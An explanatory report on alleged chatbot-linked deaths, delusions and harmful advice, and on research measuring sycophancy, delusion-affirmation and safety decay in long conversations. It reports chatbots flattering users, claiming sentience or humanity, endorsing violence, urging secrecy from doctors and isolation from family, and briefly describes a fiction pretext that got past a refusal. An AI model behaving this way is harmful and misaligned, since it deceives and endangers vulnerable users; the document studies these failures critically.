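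Alex Taylor, 35, was seriously ill before his crisis. Nolan, citing *Rolling Stone*, lists Asperger's syndrome, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, while other accounts list schizophrenia instead of schizoaffective disorder. Taylor came to believe that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. On 25 April 2025 he told the chatbot that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. After a fight with him that day, his father called the police, hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor ran at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

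ChatGPT eventually urged Taylor to seek help, but it had earlier encouraged him to "spill their blood in ways they don't know how to name", according to a review of cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues for a psychiatry podcast. Taylor had brought up violence himself, but this reply endorsed it and went further, which makes it steering. OpenAI said it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". The word "existing" is fair insofar as Taylor's illness came first, but his illness doesn't explain why ChatGPT answered a threat of bloodshed this way.

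The allegations about Jonathan Gavalas are the most extreme. He was 36, lived in Florida and was going through a divorce when he turned to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games, according to his family's lawyer, Jay Edelson. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) summarises the claims in the lawsuit that his father, Joel Gavalas, filed against Google in March 2026. Jonathan spoke to a voice version of Gemini as his wife and believed that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September 2025 he went there with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, but no truck came. His father says Gemini had sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. A few days later Jonathan died by suicide, which Gemini had described in a draft note as a way to join his AI wife.

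Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". As with the referrals in Adam Raine's chats, this may be true and still not answer the complaint, because someone who believes a sentient wife is sending him secret instructions may read a standard hotline message as part of the cover story. If the transcript bears out the father's account, Gemini steered a man towards killing strangers, and only the missing truck prevented it. So far, only the complaint and Google's short reply are public.

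Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, believed that a chatbot was a real woman. He had been exchanging romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona run by Meta, which repeatedly told him that she was real and invited him to an address in New York. He had begun to have episodes of confusion earlier in 2025, and his family could not talk him out of the trip. He fell while hurrying for a train, injured his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

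The fall was an accident that could have happened on any journey. But he would probably not have been running for that train if a company's chatbot had not told him, a confused man, that it was a person and given him somewhere to go. His belief can be explained without mental illness or a conspiracy theory. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human would address his case far more directly than a crisis protocol, because he was not suicidal and had no reason to mention distress.

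Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Futurism, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a history of alcoholism, aggressive outbursts and suicidality, and says that his former wife had obtained a restraining order. Police reports about him go back to 2018, before ChatGPT existed. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), a German psychiatric article, says his use of ChatGPT began unremarkably and became more delusional over several months.

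Soelberg posted hours of videos of his chats, so part of the record is public and was selected by him rather than by lawyers. In the videos, ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill and had been chosen for a divine purpose. It agreed that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's vents. Many of these suspicions seem to have started with Soelberg, but ChatGPT also gave him new reasons to fear his mother. When he asked it to look for hidden messages in a receipt from a Chinese restaurant, it replied that symbols on the receipt represented her and a demon. It also encouraged him to test whether she was a spy.

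Adams's estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT taught Soelberg to trust nobody else and never suggested he see a mental health professional. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. The evidence so far therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT steered him deeper into a delusion about her, but not that it steered him towards murder. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and promised to review the filings, but did not address the allegations. Microsoft did not immediately comment.

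The Soelberg lawsuit was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, but a similar killing had taken place six months earlier. In February 2025 a man in Maine killed his 32-year-old wife and injured his mother. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed his wife had become part machine. This testimony is better evidence of his state of mind than an interview with a relative, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the belief, agreed with it, or was just how he spent his days while he was becoming ill.

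### Medical and drug advice

Pierre and colleagues knew of only one earlier case of chatbot-related psychosis in the psychiatric literature, and it had a different cause. The patient became psychotic from sodium bromide, taken at a chatbot's suggestion. The harm came from a wrong answer to a practical question and can be explained without sycophancy or emotional attachment.

Bowen Wan's case may be of the same type. Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died after a seizure in February 2026. She had told ChatGPT that her medication slowed her thinking and asked about lowering the dose. She went from 400 milligrams a day to none, according to her parents' complaint, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Her parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy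 Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing the schedule for reducing her dose. They say it gave their daughter fatal advice, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

Most of this amounts to giving dangerous information to someone who had asked for it, but two details could mean that ChatGPT steered Wan. She reportedly asked about taking less of the drug, and the plan ended with her taking none. If ChatGPT proposed stopping completely, it went further than she had asked. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy* reports that her parents also allege it advised her to hide the change from her doctors. That would be worse than giving her a bad schedule, because a doctor who knew about the change could have stopped it.

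No court has tested whether the change in medication caused her death. The link is medically plausible because the drug was meant to prevent seizures, but people with epilepsy sometimes die from seizures while taking their medication as prescribed. Her medical records and the dates of the chats should do more to establish the cause than similar records can in a case of delusion, where there is no dose to measure.

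The 19-year-old American who died of an overdose in May 2025 had relied on ChatGPT for several years for guidance about drugs. He had combined alcohol, a sedative and the plant-based drug kratom. On the night he died, he asked whether the sedative would relieve nausea from the kratom, and ChatGPT told him it could help. It should have warned him and advised him to call for medical help.

His earlier chats are worse in one respect, because ChatGPT at times encouraged him, with replies such as "Hell yes—let's go full trippy mode". A service that gives drug users accurate warnings can save lives, and some people will only ask somewhere that doesn't lecture them. This reply encouraged him instead of warning him. He had already chosen to take drugs, but ChatGPT endorsed more dangerous use. His long habit also makes it hard to know what he would have done without ChatGPT. He might have taken the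 same drugs after reading an online forum, or he might have been more cautious without a source he had trusted for years.

Bad advice can also harm people by reassuring them. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The spiritual guidance may have made the advice more persuasive to him than it would have been on a medical website. But people delay seeing doctors for many reasons, and his claim depends on what he would have done without ChatGPT.

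### Violence planned by the user

In April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded several others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, who was charged with the shooting, had consulted ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and timing. The logs show that it gave him practical help with a gun shortly before the attack. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation into ChatGPT's role. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026.

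These facts support an accusation that ChatGPT assisted a killer, but they do not show that it gave him the idea, approved of it or pressed him to act. Without messages in which it did so, the case should not count as steering. The difference affects both fault and the remedy. Someone who has already decided to kill can find the same information through a search engine or in a shop, so a court would want to know how much ChatGPT added. But a search engine can't connect a series of questions about guns, crowds and timing as a person reading the conversation would.

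In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. The dispute over the case is about what OpenAI's staff did. O'Brien reports that OpenAI had found Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 through its system for detecting abuse and banned it for "furtherance of violent activities". The posts included scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some thought the posts pointed to real violence. The company's leaders decided that the posts did not meet its threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. Van Rootselaar later got round the ban with a second account.

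OpenAI's failure here is easier to see after the shooting than it was in June. Novelists and gamers also write violent scenes, and a low threshold for reporting would refer many harmless people to the police. But the staff had already judged the account dangerous enough to close. Closing it without telling anyone protected OpenAI's service more than it protected the town, especially since the ban proved easy to evade. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, since the police might have found no grounds to act eight months before it.

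Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened to impose new safety measures if the company did not adopt them. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards and changed its guidelines on when to notify the police. Its earlier threshold for notifying them resembles the one ChatGPT allegedly described to Joshua Enneking.

Refusing dangerous requests is a separate safeguard, and a killing in Wales shows how it can fail. Before murdering his mother in October 2025, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about weapons. It refused until he said he was writing a book about serial killers. OpenAI says Adam Raine used a similar excuse. A chatbot that helps novelists will sometimes be misled by people who falsely claim to be writing fiction, unless it takes their other messages into account.

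In other criminal cases, the chat log serves mainly as evidence against the user. South Korean police allege that a woman charged with two murders had asked ChatGPT whether mixing alcohol and drugs could kill someone. Florida prosecutors say a man accused of killing two doctoral students had asked it about disposing of a body. If the allegations are true, both were using the chatbot for purposes of their own, and the chats help to prove it. It would therefore be wrong to count them among people whom chatbots drove to violence.

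## What do transcripts and tests show chatbots doing?

Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI have both quoted his chats at length and still disagree about what they show. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem in two ways. Some have collected chat logs from people who believe a chatbot harmed them and counted what the logs contain. Others have given chatbots the messages of a distressed or deluded user, real or invented, and scored the replies. This work reveals much more about how chatbots behave than about how that behaviour affects people.

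### The proposed mechanism

Most accounts describe a gradual process. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a review of AI-associated psychosis, reports that cases typically begin with everyday use, and that unusual beliefs then grow as the chatbot affirms them. The review cautions that nobody has yet established a causal link. The process has roughly six steps, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

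1. Developers train the model on human approval, which favours agreement. OpenAI has described a case in which this went wrong.
2. The user voices a false belief and the chatbot accepts it. Researchers have observed this many times, in real chats and in tests.
3. The chatbot claims to be conscious or to love the user. Such claims appear in nearly all the logs that researchers have studied, but it is an inference that they make users trust the chatbot more.
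4. The user talks to it for longer. Romantic messages do tend to come before longer conversations, but someone who is already attached to a chatbot would both write such messages and stay longer.
5. The length of the conversation weakens the chatbot's safeguards. Tests have found this in several models and the reverse in others.
6. The user withdraws from family, friends and doctors. Chatbots have encouraged this in tests and in the published excerpts from Raine's chats. The evidence that anyone withdrew because of it comes from individual cases.

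The fifth step depends on the context window, the amount of text a model can draw on when it writes a reply. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original ChatGPT could use only about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some newer models can use several hundred times as much, and some also keep personal details from one session to the next. A longer window lets more of the earlier conversation shape each reply, including the user's vocabulary, tone and assumptions. People who attack chatbots exploit this by starting with harmless requests and escalating slowly.

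Nicholls and colleagues argue that AI-associated delusions could not have taken their present form without long context windows. That is plausible for someone like Allan Brooks, whose conversation ran to a million words. It is less plausible for the Belgian man who died in March 2023, because chatbots then could probably use very little of his six-week conversation at once.

### The GPT-4o update

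The best evidence for the first step comes from a flawed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI began releasing on 25 April 2025. Users quickly noticed that the updated model praised bad ideas and endorsed almost anything they told it, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Combined with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

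OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Asking users whether they were satisfied was unlikely to reveal the fault, because it came partly from training the model to satisfy them.

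The update explains little about the individual cases, because it was in general use for only a few days. Raine died two weeks before it came out, and Brooks first asked about pi roughly a week after OpenAI began to withdraw it. Nicholls and colleagues describe a slower trend, in which reports of delusions were rare for about a year after GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and became common after successive updates had made it more sycophantic. They accept that reports may have become common only because the press started paying attention.

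Experiments on ordinary users suggest that the commercial pressure towards agreement persists because people prefer chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In its experiments, people considered a personal conflict and received either sycophantic or less sycophantic replies. The sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated those replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

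Because the researchers controlled which replies people received, this experiment is better evidence of an effect on users than any chat log. But it covers only quarrels, and it measures what people said they would do after brief exposure. Even if a chatbot can make someone more stubborn in a quarrel with a friend, it may not be able to make them believe they are a prophet.

### What 19 people's chats contain

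*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by their chatbot use. Some answered a call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line, the support group that Brooks works for. Several had already told their stories to journalists, so the study partly re-examines known cases. One participant had died by suicide. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was GPT-4o 81% of the time.

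The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or a chatbot might do, such as declaring romantic interest or expressing suicidal thoughts. They had too many messages to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. A score of seven usually counted as a match, but the codes about harm and a few others required nine.

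To check this, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves without seeing Gemini's answers. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.566 between Gemini and the human majority, and 0.613 among the humans. Those figures are respectable for such a subjective task, but Gemini's errors were mostly codes it applied when the human majority did not. In the randomly chosen half of the sample, Gemini applied a code 49 times and the human majority only 25 times. The study's counts are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

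Claims of sentience are an exception. People agreed with 13 of the 14 such labels they checked, so the figure for these claims is probably the most reliable in the study. On average across the participants, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and it did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs.

The figure for sycophancy needs more caution. The researchers report it in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, although one passage of the paper gives more than 80%. Their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, as any good listener does. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of messages. More worryingly, they also told users that they or their ideas had grand or historic importance. Gemini labelled 37.5% of messages this way, but people agreed with only 4 of the 13 labels they checked.

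After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The fourth step of the mechanism is based on this correlation, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance could result from heavy use as well as cause it.

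The most alarming results concern people in crisis, but they come from only 69 messages out of nearly 400,000. Two researchers confirmed these 69 after reading every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal. Only three participants had sent five or more of them. The chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings in 66.2% of the 69 cases, and discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.

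Even that small number is uncertain. The researchers confirmed all the users' suicidal messages but relied on Gemini's labels for the replies, and they agreed with only three of the ten "facilitates self-harm" labels they checked. Any such reply is serious, but 9.9% is not a reliable estimate of how chatbots in general respond to suicidal people.

The results on violence have the same weakness. The researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others, and only two people sent five or more. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (The paper also gives 17% for encouragement in one place, probably a mix-up with the discouragement figure.) Again, only three of ten checked labels for encouraging violence were right.

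In one exchange, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it with her beside him. This exchange alone is clear evidence of steering, because the chatbot endorsed his plan and added to it.

### Who was leading whom?

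Message counts can't show whether the chatbots were leading these users or following them. In the logs, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs, but the chatbots' messages are also much longer, so each has more room for a delusional claim.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked at timing instead, using largely the same logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect fades at a steady rate with each turn. The log-odds that a speaker's next message is delusional equal a baseline plus β₁z₁ + β₂z₂, where z₁ is what remains of the effect of the speaker's own earlier messages, z₂ is what remains of the effect of the other speaker's, and β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of these two influences. Fitting the model to both speakers gives four influences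 to compare.

Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on itself, with its earlier delusional messages roughly tripling, on average, the odds that its next one would also be delusional. The model fitted the data much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on users.

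This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have developed anyway, as a sceptic might say of Ms A, the hospital patient who relapsed largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. But it isn't proof, because someone who has hardly slept for a week may write increasingly delusional messages for that reason alone, and a chatbot that matches each one will seem to be causing the escalation. Mehta and colleagues recognise that hidden causes like this could distort their results. Ruling them out would require deliberately exposing people to a chatbot that feeds delusions, which would be unethical.

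If a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies matters as much as they estimate, developers need to test both whether a model avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one. Brooks's escape fits this explanation, because Gemini was in a new conversation and had no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with.

### Do long conversations make chatbots less safe?

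Nicholls and colleagues directly tested the effect of a long conversation history. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, an early version of GPT-5 went along with him, took the name Anima, claimed to be developing a consciousness and helped him keep a log of evidence.

The researchers then gave five models the same test messages, with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. In one message, Lee said he planned to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another, he said he planned to cut off his family. When the history was included, each model received Anima's earlier replies as if it had written them. Human raters scored almost all of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them. They scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting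 or adding to the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history, while GPT-5.2's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 once it had the first 50 turns. Without the history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as philosophy or metaphor, but with it, the model quoted his earlier statements back to him as warning signs. Grok was risky from the start. It encouraged Lee in reply to a veiled message about suicide, and did much the same in four of five repeats.

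When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, both Gemini and GPT-5.2 refused to write it. Gemini warned him that his relatives would see a breakdown and might try to medicate him, which it presented as a threat to both Lee and itself. GPT-5.2 instead drafted a letter telling his family that he was not okay and did not want to cope alone. Gemini's refusal clearly encouraged Lee to withdraw from other people. A simple count of refusals would have missed this difference, which is one of the most important between the chatbots.

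The experiment also complicates the usual explanation of sycophancy. Praise did not rise and fall with risk, and some of the worst replies contained no praise. The dangerous models treated Lee's false premise as true and reasoned from it. Warmth alone doesn't explain the difference either, since Claude was the warmest model with the full history and GPT-4o was the least warm overall. Other research cited by Aquilina and colleagues has found that training a model to be warm makes it more likely to validate false beliefs. Both findings can be true if a developer can train a model to be both warm and independent.

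The study used only one fictional user, Lee, with one delusion, and the researchers mostly collected a single reply to each message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models and for using a script that adapted to the chatbot's replies. The second objection is weaker, because the script adapted only while the researchers were creating the history, and all five models then received the same text.

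A test based on real chats gives a less comforting picture of long conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 people in the collection described above. The model being tested receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then scores that reply for 16 behaviours from the earlier study.

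When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4, a later model than the one that did so well with Lee, also showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often when it had more history. The results may differ from Lee's because Lee's history contains unusually plain signs of illness, whereas a real person's may be hard to spot among messages about screenplays, business plans and physics.

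### Distress inside a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues found a more specific failure. They used a language model to play 30 fictional people, each in two matched versions of a 16-turn conversation. The person became more distressed in both versions and finally mentioned harming themselves or someone else, but they held a delusion in only one. This let the researchers see what difference the delusion made across 4,200 conversations with six models. They scored safety with measures from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an earlier test of how models respond to delusions.

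With no special instructions, every model confirmed false beliefs in fewer than 6% of its replies when the conversation contained no delusion. With the delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5%, while Meta's Llama-3.3-70B reached 41% and three smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, reached 53% to 61%. In the last and most dangerous phase, one of the small models, OLMo-3-7B, pointed the user towards help in 37.2% of its replies without the delusion but only 8.3% with it.

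These models could identify the distress but failed to act on it. When the researchers asked them to rate it, they labelled it "moderate" in at least 88% of the final turns, even with a delusion present. If someone says that hurting themselves serves a spiritual purpose, a model that has already agreed with that has little reason to object.

The researchers tried simple remedies on the four open models. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying made harmful replies less common, but the benefit disappeared when the user was deluded. Telling it to check for a delusion, and adding guidance on how to respond, reduced how often it confirmed one. But some models were bad at the check. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the deluded messages, and Llama-3.1-8B reported a delusion in 62% of the messages that had none. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a similar benefit in simulated conversations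 when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of the user's delusional language. With the weaker models, a crisis protocol that checks only for distress may therefore be least helpful to people whose distress is part of a delusion.

The broadest of these audits, *SIM-VAIL* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), looks beyond delusions. Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues paired chatbots with simulated users, each with a psychiatric vulnerability and a particular aim, and scored every turn. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, they ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, using 30 user profiles that covered five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis.

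Most of the chatbots behaved in concerning ways with almost every type of user, and the problems usually built up over several turns. Whether a reply was harmful also depended on the user, because a reply that would support most people can worsen a particular illness. Repeated reassurance, for example, comforts many anxious people but can keep a compulsion going in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. This makes it difficult to write one rule for how a chatbot should talk to everybody.

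### Do newer models do better?

The best newer chatbots behave much better than older ones. *SIM-VAIL* found less concerning behaviour in newer models, and OpenAI's products show the change most clearly. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o behaved in delusional ways in 50.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Delusional behaviour here means endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the model lacks or talking about its awakening. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in fewer than 1% of the replies scored for that behaviour.

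Comparing GPT-5.4 with the chatbots in the original transcripts, which scored 86.2% on the same measure, would exaggerate the progress. The researchers chose passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies for which the model is known, and even it scored far lower when the researchers ran it again. They add that the real ChatGPT may also have had memories and hidden instructions that the test left out, so the test could understate how badly users' own chatbots behave.

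Newer models have not always been safer. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, which showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20 still scored about 70% for delusional behaviour. One small model in Alibaba's Qwen family scored about 13%, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies.

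How risky a model is appears to depend more on the choices of the company that made it than on when it was released. The four newer models that Nicholls and colleagues tested came out within a month of each other in late 2025, and two were at least as risky as GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that companies can prevent these failures. That is a fair conclusion about the models' replies, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already released models that mostly avoided the failures. None of these tests covers the models released in autumn 2026.

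### What a simulated user cannot show

Aquilina and colleagues used simulated users, so they could measure whether a chatbot confirmed a delusion but not whether anyone became more deluded as a result. Simulated users also can't lose sleep, stop taking their medication or drive to a warehouse with a knife. They were scripted to become steadily more distressed over 16 turns, whereas real distress comes and goes, and real conversations can last much longer. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks.

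Replaying real chats makes the messages more authentic, but the user cannot respond to what the new model says. In *DelusionEval*, the user's next message is always the one that the real person sent to the original chatbot. If a new model tells the user to see a doctor, the test cannot show whether the person would have gone, argued or started a new conversation. The model also has to continue from bad replies that it might never have given, which could make it look worse than it is in normal use.

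Testers also tend to connect to models through the interface for software developers, which can differ from the public app. A good score through that interface is therefore weak evidence about the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two directly and notes that researchers almost never test the apps.

A reply that every rater calls safe may still not help. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often fails. Clinicians try to acknowledge the person's distress without agreeing with the belief. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe in the simulations, but Claude's replies were more dismissive of the user's feelings. A real person might find that kind of reply steadying, or might look for a chatbot that agrees with them.

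## How much can individual cases prove?

Simulations can show what a chatbot writes, but they involve no real person who could be harmed. Reported cases describe people who did come to harm, but most of what is known about them is anecdotal evidence, meaning reports of individual cases gathered without a comparison group or a known number of people exposed. Medicine has relied on such reports for decades to find out which drugs are dangerous, and drug-safety specialists have worked out in some detail how far to trust them.

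### Can it, did it, and how often?

In the Institute of Medicine's *Adverse Events Associated with Childhood Vaccines* (1994), an American expert committee pointed out that a statement such as "Vaccine x causes GBS" (Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease) could mean several things. "Chatbots cause suicide" is just as ambiguous. It runs together three questions:

- Can a chatbot cause this kind of harm at all?
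- Did a chatbot cause it in this person's case?
- How often does it happen?

Researchers usually use controlled studies to determine whether something can cause harm. For vaccines, the Institute of Medicine explained, they compare how often an illness occurs in vaccinated people and in otherwise similar unvaccinated people. Case reports can't supply that comparison, but a single proven case is enough to show that something can cause harm.

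Whether a chatbot harmed a particular person depends on what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe this, so an investigator has to infer it from the person's history, the timing and the chats. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI points to his earlier suicidal thoughts and his parents point to ChatGPT's replies, and both are relevant.

Case reports cannot show how often the harm happens, however many are collected. Calculating a rate also requires the number of people exposed, which case reports do not provide. The count of cases is unreliable too, because many people never report what happened to them.

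According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, most of the vaccine committee's data came from case reports and uncontrolled studies. The committee still found that the evidence favoured a causal link between diphtheria and tetanus vaccines and Guillain-Barré syndrome, but it stressed that the risk of getting such conditions from vaccines was extremely low. A legislator who heard about the link but not the low risk would probably have made a bad law.

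### How drug safety handles a single report

When doctors suspect that a medicine has harmed a patient, they can report it to a national monitoring centre. Most of these reports are inconclusive. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme, publishes a scheme for judging each one. The assessor considers whether the problem followed the drug at a plausible interval, whether another illness or drug could explain it, and whether the patient improved after stopping. If the patient took the drug again, the assessor also checks whether the problem came back, but doctors can rarely justify restarting a suspect drug just to find out.

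The scheme was designed for medicines, and the last column of this table is only a rough attempt to apply it to chatbots.

| Category | What the assessor needs | A chatbot case that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping, a specific medical disorder and, if necessary, a return after restarting | None of the suicides or delusions |
| Probable | Reasonable timing, other causes unlikely, recovery after stopping | Allan Brooks, if cannabis and lost sleep mattered little |
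| Possible | Reasonable timing, but other causes could also explain the event | Adam Raine; Ms A, the hospital patient |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing and a plausible alternative | An invented one: a breakdown years after some help with homework |
| Conditional | More data, which someone is seeking or examining | Mathias Habib |
| Unassessable | Information too thin or contradictory to judge, with no way of adding to it | An anonymous account with no chat log |

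The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's scale for judging whether a drug caused a harm reserves its top category, "certain", for specific, recognisable events, such as a severe allergic reaction straight after an injection. Suicide and delusion have many causes and look much the same whatever the cause, so even a damning chatbot transcript could not place a suicide in that category.

Ms A's case shows how easily a summary can make a report look stronger than it is. Apart from the chatbot, lost sleep and her stimulant could also explain her relapse, and because she had changed models, the exposure may not have been the same. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists "symptom recurrence with continued AI use after medication discontinuation", which makes the relapse look like a drug reaction that came back when the patient restarted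 the drug.

Stopping is also harder to interpret with a chatbot than with a drug. A doctor can take a patient off a drug while the patient is still ill, but someone like Brooks leaves the conversation because he has begun to doubt it. Stopping may have helped him recover, or he may have stopped because he was already recovering. Dose is hard to interpret for the same reason. Heavier use before a crisis could mean that the chatbot was making the person worse, or that the person was using it more because they were getting worse.

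Shah and Morrin reasoned much as a drug-safety assessor would about the man whose psychosis they attributed to a substance, treating the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot mattered. UMC's scheme can't show that either, because UMC says such assessments can neither prove a connection nor measure how much a drug contributed.

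These reports are mainly useful for revealing a safety signal, a pattern that suggests a possible harm and calls for investigation but doesn't prove a cause. UMC's *Clinical assessment* notes that a signal typically requires more than one report. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests that regulators could log mental health harms from AI in a similar way. The review also warns against defining a new syndrome too early from a handful of anecdotes, since existing diagnoses may already cover these patients.

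### When one anecdote is enough

Some reports need no further confirmation. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction that a single well-documented case can establish, and compare each to evidence at a crime scene:

- The drug itself forms the damage, as when a kidney stone consists mostly of the diuretic triamterene. This catches the suspect red-handed.
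- The injury has a telltale place or pattern, such as a mouth ulcer where someone held an aspirin. This is like seeing the suspect commit the crime.
- A physical test reproduces the reaction, such as applying the drug to the skin and exposing it to light. This recreates the crime.
- An infection comes from the same organism as the one in the product, which leaves the suspect's fingerprints all over the scene.

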